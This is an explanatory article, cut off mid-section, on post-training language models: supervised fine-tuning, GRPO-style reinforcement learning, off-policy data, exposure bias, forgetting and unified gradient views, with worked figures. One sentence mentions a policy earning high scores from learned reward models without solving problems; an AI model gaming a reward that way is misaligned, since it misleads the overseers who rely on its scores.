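# Training language models on demonstrations and rewards at once: combined supervised and reinforcement objectives

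## Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and what off-policy means

Large language models learn in two broad phases. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. In post-training, developers adjust the network so that it follows instructions, answers questions or solves problems. Post-training mainly uses two kinds of training signal. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce demonstrations, which are responses written by a person or a stronger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually run SFT first and RL afterwards. A growing group of methods combines both signals in one stage, and researchers disagree about whether this produces better models than running SFT and then RL.

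### The model as a policy

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe this process in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The prompt plus the tokens written so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the finished response is a trajectory. The model is then a policy: a rule that gives every possible action a probability in every state. A policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ the probability

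$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\times\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_{<2})\times\cdots\times\pi_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_{<n}), \qquad n=|y|.$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$. Each chosen token becomes part of the state for all later ones, so a small change early in a solution can make the rest quite different.

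Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over next tokens. At a state $s$ it equals $-\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s)\log \pi_\theta(v \mid s)$, summed over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If one token holds nearly all the probability, entropy is close to zero and repeated sampling returns nearly the same text each time. Low entropy hinders RL, which learns by comparing different attempts.

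### Learning from demonstrations

SFT minimises the negative log-probability of the demonstrations. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write the loss token by token:

$$\ell_\theta(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} -\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

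Here $\ell_\theta(x,y)$ is the loss on a single demonstration, $\mathcal{D}$ is the fixed dataset of prompts and demonstrations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that dataset. A demonstration token adds about 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it probability 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gives it probability 0.01. The loss includes no reward and treats every token of the demonstration as the right answer at its position, even where the choice of wording was arbitrary.

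### Learning from scored attempts

The RL objective is the average reward of the model's own responses. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, state it as

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$. The important difference from SFT sits in the subscript: $y$ now comes from $\pi_\theta$ itself. A response that the model generates during training is a rollout.

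For mathematics and programming, the reward is often verifiable, meaning that an automatic check supplies it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model of the same name, describes using a rule to compare the final answer with a known solution, and a compiler to run code against test cases. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because a policy can get high scores from such models without solving the problem.

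A raw reward is a poor guide to how hard an update should push, since a score of 1 means little on a prompt that the model always solves. RL methods therefore use an advantage, which is how much better a response scored than some average. An older and widely used algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates that average with a second network, often about as large as the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the second network. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another:

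$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in rollout $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$, whether or not that token helped.

Take a prompt with 8 rollouts, of which 2 are correct, and let a correct answer earn 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each wrong one $(0-0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. These figures use the standard deviation that divides by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) spells it out. Dividing by $G-1$ gives +1.62 and −0.54 instead, an instance of the dependence on convention that *OR Else* (2026) points out. The same arithmetic for other outcomes of the 8 attempts gives:

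| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The formula would divide zero by zero in the top and bottom rows. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, so the advantage is exactly zero.

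### The importance ratio and clipping

Generating rollouts is expensive, so developers often take several update steps on one batch. After the first step the policy has already moved away from the version that wrote the batch. GRPO tracks the change with an importance ratio for each token, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it:

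$$\rho_{i,t} = \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}).$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$ of rollout $i$, and $s_{i,t}$ is the state before it, meaning the prompt plus the rollout's earlier tokens.

GRPO also clips this ratio, replacing any value outside the interval from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest endpoint. If $\bar\rho_{i,t}$ is the clipped ratio, rollout $i$ contributes an average over its tokens:

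$$M_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\bar\rho_{i,t}A_i\big).$$

The full objective, which training maximises, averages these contributions over the group:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M_1+\dots+M_G}{G}\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The last term is a penalty of strength $\beta$ on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Some later recipes omit this penalty.

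GRPO takes the ratio and the clipping from PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ among other values. At that setting, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio passes 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, a token with a positive advantage whose probability has dropped by half still contributes a gradient that raises that probability. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy earns 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no clipping or other restraint. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio further outside this range, but as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement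 Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes, it puts no hard limit on the ratio.

The limit is proportional, which makes it much tighter for rare tokens. *DAPO* (2025) gives an example with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. A token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping takes effect, while a token at 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which it can never reach because probabilities can't exceed 1. Entropy fell quickly in the paper's early runs, and the rollouts in some groups became nearly identical, so *DAPO* raised $\varepsilon$ for the upper limit to 0.28 to leave rare tokens more room. Demonstrations often contain rare tokens, so the tighter limit also matters when training on expert text with a clipped objective.

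### On-policy and off-policy data

Data are on-policy if the current model sampled them and off-policy if they came from anywhere else. Zhao and colleagues classify data by origin alone, so human demonstrations, a teacher model's outputs and responses saved from earlier versions of the same model are all off-policy. The preference pairs used in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains on a preferred and a rejected response without a separate reward model, are usually off-policy too.

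Correctness plays no part in this definition. Suppose a model solves quadratic equations with the standard formula in 99 of every 100 rollouts, and every demonstration in the dataset completes the square. Both methods reach the right roots. SFT nevertheless trains the model almost entirely on states that it rarely visits, and says nothing about the slips that it makes when applying the formula. Yu and colleagues report that direct training on expert solutions often creates a mismatch of this kind, which can damage abilities that the model already had. (A related problem, exposure bias, arises because the model trains on an expert's prefixes but must continue its own when in use.)

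*DeepSeekMath* reports a fairly clean test of whether it matters which model wrote the training solutions when correctness is held fixed. Shao and colleagues took a 1.3-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT and trained it further on solutions that had passed a correctness check. They used the same loss in two runs, one with solutions the initial model had written in advance and one with new solutions written by the current model throughout training. The runs scored about equally early on, but the one with new solutions later moved clearly ahead on both benchmarks, as the model in training drifted away from the initial model. If anything, the effect would be larger for demonstrations, because an expert's solutions would differ more from the learner's own at the start of training.

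In practice, data can be more or less off-policy. *DeepSeek-R1* describes splitting each batch of 8,192 rollouts into 16 parts and updating the model on each in turn, so all parts after the first are slightly off-policy. The importance ratio can compensate for this because the training system knows the probability with which the old policy chose each token. The distribution that produced a piece of data is called its behaviour policy, and its probabilities form the denominator of the ratio. When a human wrote the data, those probabilities are unknown, so the ratio can't be calculated.

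### The usual order: SFT, then RL

Jiang and colleagues observe that developers mostly apply the two methods in sequence, with SFT first and then RL. The supervised stage is meant to teach the model a usable format and ways of reasoning that the pretrained model does not reliably produce, and the RL stage is meant to raise the success rate of the model's own attempts. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from mathematics. AIME and AMC use problems from American school competitions, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems. All three measure how often a model reaches the correct final answer.

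DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known example of SFT followed by RL. DeepSeek fine-tuned a pretrained model on a few thousand long worked solutions, applied GRPO, then did a second round of SFT and RL. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two purposes for the small first step: teaching the model to reason before it answers, and preventing unstable training. R1-Zero, a variant DeepSeek trained with no SFT, casts some doubt on the second purpose, because its accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers were less readable, though, with English and Chinese mixed in the same solution. For a strong pretrained model, the supervised stage may therefore do more to improve the form of the answers than their accuracy.

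According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), DeepSeek sampled the demonstrations in this pipeline from R1-Zero and filtered them heavily. The book calls them on-policy, but by the stricter definition they are off-policy because a model with different parameters generated them. Both models were trained from the same base, so their policies are presumably similar.

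### Prompts that give no signal

If none of the 8 rollouts is correct, every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0. The prompt then contributes nothing to the reward part of the update, and the model learns nothing from its eight attempts. An all-correct group has the same effect, but less is lost because the model can already solve the problem. The change from zero successes to one is abrupt, since a single correct rollout out of 8 would have received an advantage of +2.65, the largest in the table.

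If attempts are independent, all $G$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving the prompt in one attempt. For groups of 16, *I-SDPO* (2026) reports that about 18.5% fail entirely at $p = 0.1$, 2.8% at $p = 0.2$ and 0.3% at $p = 0.3$. The problem is therefore concentrated in hard prompts. At $p = 0.01$, the formula gives 85% for 16 rollouts and 53% for 64, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*. At $p = 0$, no amount of sampling helps. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls this region the dead zone and finds that many problems fall in it, with plain GRPO solving only about 35% of a hard set when allowed 16 attempts at each problem.

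*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the share of prompts with no correct rollout across training checkpoints and found a correlation of −0.86 with model performance. This correlation is weaker evidence for the mechanism than it looks, because a worse model fails more prompts whatever the cause. However, the mechanism follows from the definition of the advantage.

One response is to discard such prompts. *DAPO* keeps sampling until its batch contains only prompts with both correct and incorrect rollouts, and adding this filter as the last of several changes raised its AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50. The filter gives every update a full batch of useful comparisons, but the model never trains on the problems it cannot yet solve, where it has most to learn. SFT beforehand can shrink that set by raising $p$, but any prompt the model still cannot solve when RL begins contributes nothing to training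 until improvement on other prompts happens to make it solvable.

A demonstration provides a correct response to such a prompt, so the model does not have to find one first. This is the most direct reason to use demonstrations in reinforcement learning. Using them also creates the off-policy problem, because the expert's solution is used in an objective designed for text that the model wrote itself.

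## Why a separate supervised stage leaves a mismatch

When developers run SFT first and RL afterwards, the model learns from demonstrations only in the supervised stage. Two mismatches arise there, both from training on text that someone else wrote. Papers often conflate them, but they have different causes and remedies.

### Unfamiliar contexts and improbable tokens

Exposure bias is the mismatch between the expert-written prefixes a model continues in training and the prefixes it writes itself in use. Suppose that halfway through a solution the model multiplies 7 by 8 and writes 54. If the demonstrations contain no errors, SFT has given the model no practice in continuing after this one. It may correct the error or build on it, depending on what it learned in pretraining.

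The other mismatch is in the tokens themselves. Some of the expert's tokens are very improbable under the model, even on problems that the model can solve in its own words, and SFT pushes hardest on exactly these. Before a network turns its outputs into probabilities, it gives each token $v$ in the vocabulary a score $z_v$. The derivative of the SFT loss at position $t$ with respect to that score is

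$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_v}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big] = \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t}) - \mathbf{1}[v=y_t],$$

where the last term is 1 for the expert's token and 0 for every other token. An expert token at probability 0.9 therefore gets an upward push of 0.1, and one at probability 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. The size of the push does not depend on whether the token carries a useful idea or only a habit of phrasing. Because the same parameters produce every token, fitting an unfamiliar phrase also shifts probabilities elsewhere, including in text that the model already wrote well.

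Longer training on the demonstrations can remove the mismatch in tokens, since the expert's tokens become probable. It leaves the contexts as they were.

### How small errors compound

Exposure bias gets worse as responses get longer. The standard argument for this comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), who studied behaviour cloning, the name for supervised imitation in robotics and game playing. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) restates the result and examines where it holds.

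Let $e$ be the probability, at each step and in states that the expert reaches, that the learner acts differently from the expert. Let the task last $T$ steps, with up to one point to earn at each. The chance that the learner first departs from the expert at step $t$ is at most $e$. The departure may take it to a state that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it then loses that point and all the remaining ones, $T-t+1$ in total. Adding up over the steps gives

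$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi_\theta) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e\,(T-t+1) \;=\; \frac{e\,T(T+1)}{2},$$

where $J$ is the average total reward and $\pi_E$ is the expert. The loss can thus grow with the square of the length. Ross and Bagnell found a task with only three states in which it does, so the quadratic rate is not just an artefact of loose algebra.

With a 0.1% chance of departure per token, the chance of getting through $T$ tokens without one is $0.999^T$:

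| Tokens | Chance of no departure | Points lost if a departure costs one step | Points lost if it costs all remaining steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 | 368 |
| 6,000 | 0.2% | 6 | 5,003 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 tokens multiplies the worst-case loss by about 75.

The problem is less severe for language in some respects. Many departures are harmless, because a synonym or a reordered step does not spoil a proof, and a model can sometimes notice a mistake and go back. A verifiable reward is also usually a single point given at the end, so the worst-case loss grows with $eT$ and can't exceed 1, however long the response is. Even so, a 63% chance of at least one departure in 1,000 tokens is high if the model has no practice in recovering.

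Training for more epochs, or passes over the dataset, doesn't provide that practice, because each pass repeats the prefixes in the same 5,000 demonstrations. Extra passes can lower $e$ on those prefixes, at least until the model overfits, but they add no prefixes that contain a slip. New demonstrations from the same expert help only a little more with this, because they also follow the expert's path. The DAgger algorithm addresses the problem by asking the expert what to do in states the learner has reached.

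### When imitation escapes the growth

The quadratic bound takes $e$ as given. Foster and colleagues instead analyse how small $e$ becomes with a given number of demonstrations, and their result is much more favourable to SFT.

The older analysis counts mistakes step by step. With $n$ demonstrations and a set $\Pi$ of policies that training can choose from, it guarantees an error rate of order $\log|\Pi|/n$. This guarantee does not improve with longer demonstrations, because the steps within one demonstration depend on one another. Foster and colleagues analyse the logarithmic loss, which is the loss that SFT uses. Summed over a response, it equals minus the log-probability of the whole response, so a low loss means that the learner matches the expert over entire trajectories. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, they obtain

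$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi_\theta) \;\lesssim\; \frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $R$ is the range of the total reward and $\lesssim$ hides constant factors. The length $T$ has disappeared. If a response earns a single point at the end, $R=1$ and longer responses need no more demonstrations. If every step can earn a point, $R=T$ and the loss grows in proportion to length, not to its square.

This holds only if every step uses the same parameters, as in a language model. With separate parameters for each step, a factor of $T$ comes back. The set $\Pi$ must also contain the expert, so the network must be able to reproduce it exactly, which is doubtful when a small model imitates a much larger one. Finally, $\log|\Pi|$ is roughly the number of bits needed to specify the network, which for billions of parameters far exceeds a few thousand demonstrations. The formula therefore guarantees very little at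 that scale, although networks often learn from far less data than such counts suggest.

A language model that samples its answers is also a stochastic expert. For such experts, Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when every step carries reward, but they obtain linear growth under a condition similar to being able to recover from mistakes.

Their experiments mostly agree with the favourable case. They trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and varied the length of the episodes. With rewards scaled to remove the effect of length, the gap between imitator and expert was no wider in longer episodes. Small tests on text generation gave similar but less clear results.

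The amount of exposure bias from imitation therefore depends on how well the model has fitted the expert. The fit is likely to be poor when demonstrations are few, training is short, or the expert writes very differently from the learner. These conditions are all common in SFT for reasoning.

### What SFT does to a model with habits of its own

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, tracked a model through such a period of poor fit. They took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that already had a settled way of answering, and fine-tuned it on solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell over the first few epochs, rose above its starting level, then slipped slightly. Their name for this is a "shift-readapt-overfit" progression. (The paper also proposes CHORD, a method that adds the SFT and RL losses with a changing weight.)

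Their main mathematics experiments used 5,000 demonstrations for SFT and a separate 20,000 problems for RL:

| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 659 |
| SFT, one epoch | 42.5 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 9,966 |
| SFT, best checkpoint | 55.9 | 15.8 | 15.2 | 8,442 |
| RL only | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 1,423 |
| SFT, one epoch, then RL | 52.5 | 11.9 | 11.6 | 1,322 |
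| SFT, best checkpoint, then RL | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 4,830 |

Zhang and colleagues picked the best checkpoint by its score on the test set, so the comparison favors it. Each year's AIME also has only 30 problems, so a difference of a point or two means little. But scores also dropped after one epoch in a separate experiment on tool use, where Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct trained on 500 demonstrations and its overall score fell from 46.2 to 34.0. Its best checkpoint reached 69.8.

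Response lengths suggest how the two mismatches combine. Solutions from the expert, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 6,132 tokens, about nine times the 659-token average of the model's own answers. After one epoch, the model's answers averaged nearly 10,000 tokens. Harder test problems may account for part of this, but the same figure would result if the model had learned to write at length but not yet when to stop. If the model has a 0.1% chance of departing from the expert at each token, it has a 52% chance of completing a 659-token answer without departing, but only a 0.2% chance for a 6,132-token answer. Imitating an expert that writes long solutions therefore exposes the model to far more of its own mistakes at the point in training when it is worst at following the expert.

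If unfamiliar style is part of the problem, an expert whose style is closer to the learner's should do less harm. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a weaker expert whose style was closer to the Llama model's. Methods that relied heavily on imitation, including SFT followed by RL, could gain more from the expert with the closer style. Zhang and colleagues also found that the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was more likely to collapse when trained on the same expert data, which is consistent with the condition that the learner must be able to represent its expert.

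*SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which shares its name with a method that combines the two losses, compared token probabilities in a model's responses before and after each kind of training. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model without instruction training. SFT changed probabilities throughout the response, while RL changed those of a small subset of tokens and left most numbers and statements of mathematical proof alone. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the changes from RL clustered near zero, and those from SFT were much larger.

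A large change can still improve a model. SFT raised this base model's average on the five benchmarks from 34.0 to 47.3, and RL alone raised it to 49.4. A base model has a less settled style to disrupt, which may be why SFT looks better here than in the first epoch of the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct experiment.

The order of the stages mattered much more. SFT followed by RL averaged 52.5, while RL followed by SFT averaged 37.4. In the second order, the supervised stage erased most of the gain from RL and left the model well below the 47.3 that SFT alone reached from the base model. On AIME 2024, the model scored 10.5, below the base model's 14.1. Adding a KL penalty to hold the model near its starting point raised the average only to 38.3. A 2026 replication found faults in supervised baselines in this area, so the scores for SFT and SFT-then-RL may be too low. However, those faults are unlikely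 to explain the 15-point difference between the two orders.

Fu and colleagues attribute the failure to entropy. RL leaves a policy with very low entropy, and when they applied SFT to it, entropy rose sharply as accuracy dropped, then declined and levelled off after about 90 steps. They conclude that RL makes a model less able to learn from later training. The mismatch in tokens is a simpler contributing cause. A policy that concentrates probability on its own phrasing leaves very little for other phrasing, so the same demonstrations are less probable after RL than before it.

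### What a later RL stage can repair

RL is well suited to correcting exposure bias because it trains the model on its own prefixes, including those with mistakes, and rewards continuations that still reach the right answer. In the CHORD experiments, RL after one epoch of SFT raised the AMC score from 42.5 to 52.5 and cut the average response length from 9,966 tokens to 1,322.

But that outcome is close to what RL achieved without SFT, at 52.1 on AMC and 1,423 tokens. The two results are even closer on tool use, with overall scores of 77.2 and 77.1 and average lengths of 119 and 118 tokens. Except on AIME 2025, where the model with SFT stayed about three points ahead, RL seems to have repaired the damage from a short supervised stage largely by undoing that stage's effects. The best checkpoint kept more of those effects, still writing 4,830 tokens on mathematics after RL and scoring higher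 on all three competitions. On tool use, the extra imitation left it slightly behind, at 76.1.

*SRFT* makes the same observation using distances between models. Fu and colleagues measured how far each model's token probabilities lay from those of three reference models: the base model, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model. SFT moved the model far from the base. The RL stage that followed improved its performance and moved it closer to the base again. They infer that SFT had overshot. This is plausible, but the distances don't show which of the changes made by SFT were unnecessary, and SFT followed by RL still performed better than either stage alone.

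RL cannot correct a failure unless some rollouts avoid it and earn a reward. If SFT teaches a model to start a problem the expert's way but the model never finishes it correctly, RL gets no signal from that problem. If some rollouts succeed with an older, easier method, RL makes that method more likely and the expert's approach less likely, even where the expert's approach would have been better with more practice. The demonstrations could help by showing the model how to continue, but SFT usually comes first, so they are no longer part of training when RL begins.

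The RL stage can also erode what SFT taught. Fu and colleagues ran 350 steps of SFT followed by 150 of RL and saw accuracy dip at the start of the RL stage before it recovered. They suggest two explanations, which the experiment does not separate: RL may have made the model forget some of what it learned from the demonstrations, and the demonstrations may not have been ideal solutions in the first place.

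Developers therefore have to decide when to stop SFT, but accuracy at the end of the supervised stage is an unreliable guide. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that models that were stronger on logic puzzles after SFT could end up weaker than others after identical RL.

### Forgetting follows the data

A later stage on the same task also does little to repair losses on other tasks. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured these losses by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and testing it on unrelated benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that SFT and GRPO could reach. GRPO had no KL penalty, so nothing explicitly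 kept it close to the starting model. As GRPO improved on the new task, performance on the old ones barely changed. SFT reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more on the old ones, especially after training on mathematics.

They then looked for a quantity that would predict the amount of forgetting whichever method caused it. The best predictor was the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$ to the trained policy $\pi$, measured only on prompts from the new task:

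$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right].$$

This quantity is large when the trained model gives little probability to answers it used to write. A quadratic function of it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a toy task with a small image classifier, it explained 96%, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%.

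The theoretical part explains why RL tends to make this kind of change small. For example, a model might solve quadratics correctly by the formula 60% of the time and by completing the square 10% of the time, and get the other 30% wrong. Keeping only the correct answers and rescaling gives 86% formula and 14% completing the square. Of all distributions that are always correct, this one is closest to the original, with $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0) = -\log 0.7 \approx 0.36$. Training on demonstrations that always complete the square also leads to perfect accuracy, but with a divergence of $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.30$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with rewards of 0 or 1, policy-gradient RL converges to the closest fully correct policy available. The theorem measures divergence in the opposite direction from the quantity that best predicted forgetting, but the two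 were almost equally good predictors in the toy task, at 93% and 96%, so the difference may not matter much.

Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own text and uses wrong answers, and either difference might protect old abilities. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task. Models trained with GRPO, or with a simplified version that learned only from correct rollouts, forgot little. Models trained with SFT, or with an offline method that used wrong answers as well as correct ones, forgot more. The reduction in forgetting therefore came from training on the model's own samples.

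The RL objective was not essential. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model had the same trade-off as RL, and in the toy task SFT did better than RL when the researchers calculated the closest perfectly accurate set of labels and trained on that. These results suggest that the data explains the trade-off, though Shenfeld and colleagues did not test much larger models. They also do not know why a larger shift on one task damages others.

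### How far better SFT data can close the gap

If the data matter this much, some of RL's apparent advantage in transferring to new tasks may come from unequal data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and measuring its average score on 12 benchmarks of reasoning in other areas. The base model scored 33.8, and RL raised the score to 43.8.

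For SFT they used solutions from Qwen3-14B, a stronger teacher, or from the RL-trained version of the same base model. They first kept one correct solution per problem. RL, however, had used eight rollouts per problem, so they also built sets of about 138,000 solutions to match:

| Source of the SFT solutions | One correct solution per problem | Number matched to RL |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher only | 34.9 | 36.7 |
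| RL-trained model only | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% teacher | 38.7 | 44.4 |

With the larger sets, SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions matched RL. The 90/10 mixture scored highest, but its 0.6 lead over RL is within the evaluation's uncertainty, since each average has a standard error of about 0.4. Hou and colleagues also did not repeat training with different random seeds, so the results support a tie between the mixture and RL more than an advantage for the mixture. Results were similar with a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, with 42.5 for RL, 42.6 for an even mixture and 39.7 for the teacher alone.

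The number of different solutions mattered more than the amount of computation. When the researchers kept computation roughly constant but repeated a smaller set for several epochs, general reasoning got worse. One reason may be that a larger set includes more varied methods. When the researchers had another language model label the methods in the RL-trained model's solutions, they found 101 well-represented methods with one solution per problem and 132 with eight. About 71% of the solutions in the matched sets ended in wrong answers. Replacing around 10,000 of these with correct ones did not help, perhaps because most of the steps in the wrong solutions were sound.

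Some of the gap they closed may also have come from answer format. With one solution per problem, the model trained on teacher data scored 1.1 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options, where guessing would score about 10. A score that low suggests the model wasn't giving answers in a form that could be graded. MMLU-Pro and the closely related MMLU-Pro+ account for about 6.3 of the 8.9 points by which this model trailed RL.

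The successful datasets also depended on RL, because a developer must train a model with RL before collecting its solutions. They provide little support for using expert demonstrations alone. With the same number of solutions, the model trained on the stronger teacher's data scored about seven points lower.

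## Writing both signals as one gradient, and whether they conflict

When SFT and RL share a training stage, the model is trained on two gradients, one from demonstrations and one from its own rollouts. Both can be written in the same form, but this does not show whether an update that helps one loss harms the other. Some researchers nevertheless conclude from the shared form that the two signals work together.

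### SFT as a policy gradient

The RL objective is the average reward, which is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$ over all possible responses. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, estimates this average from rollouts.

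SFT does not sample from the model. For a prompt with demonstration $y^*$, it follows $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, rewrite this as an average over the model's own responses. They express the single term as a sum over all responses, using an indicator that is 1 for the demonstration and 0 for everything else, and then multiply and divide by $\pi_\theta$:

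$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x) = \sum_y \mathbf{1}[y=y^*]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\underbrace{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}_{\text{reward}}\;\underbrace{\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}}_{\text{weight}}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big].$$

The supervised gradient replaces the reward in the RL gradient with an indicator and adds the weight $1/\pi_\theta$. The indicator is 1 if the response reproduces the demonstration word for word and 0 otherwise, even if the response is a correct answer in different words.

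The weight makes up for how rarely the model would write the demonstration itself. If the model gives each token of a 100-token demonstration a probability of 0.9, it would write that demonstration about once in 38,000 attempts. Multiplying that one success by 38,000 makes the average as large as if the model had written the demonstration every time. At 0.8 per token, the weight is about 5 billion.

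Gan and colleagues call the result "gradient explosion" and blame it for memorisation and overfitting. The term overstates the problem, because SFT computes $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ directly and never multiplies a sampled gradient by 5 billion. Its push on any one token's score can't exceed 1. The weight does increase the emphasis on unfamiliar text. Without it, RL with the same indicator reward would push an expert token at probability 0.01 by only $0.01\times0.99\approx0.01$ on average, against 0.99 under SFT. For a token at 0.9, the push would fall only from 0.1 to 0.09. Training did become much more volatile when Gan and colleagues removed the part of their method that limits this weight. Several other methods that reweight individual expert tokens start from the same derivation.

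The importance weight is needed only when the demonstrations come from a policy other than the current model. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Gelberg and colleagues, 2025) proves that running SFT on correct responses sampled from the current model updates it in the same direction as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. The model already produces each response as often as its own probabilities dictate, so no weight is needed to correct for rare responses. Five rounds of such training more than doubled the number of planning problems that Qwen3 4B solved in each of three domains, but the researchers also reused solutions from earlier rounds and favoured short plans, so this was not pure REINFORCE.

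### One objective with two terms

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, start from an objective that covers both kinds of training:

$$\mathcal{J}_\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mu\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

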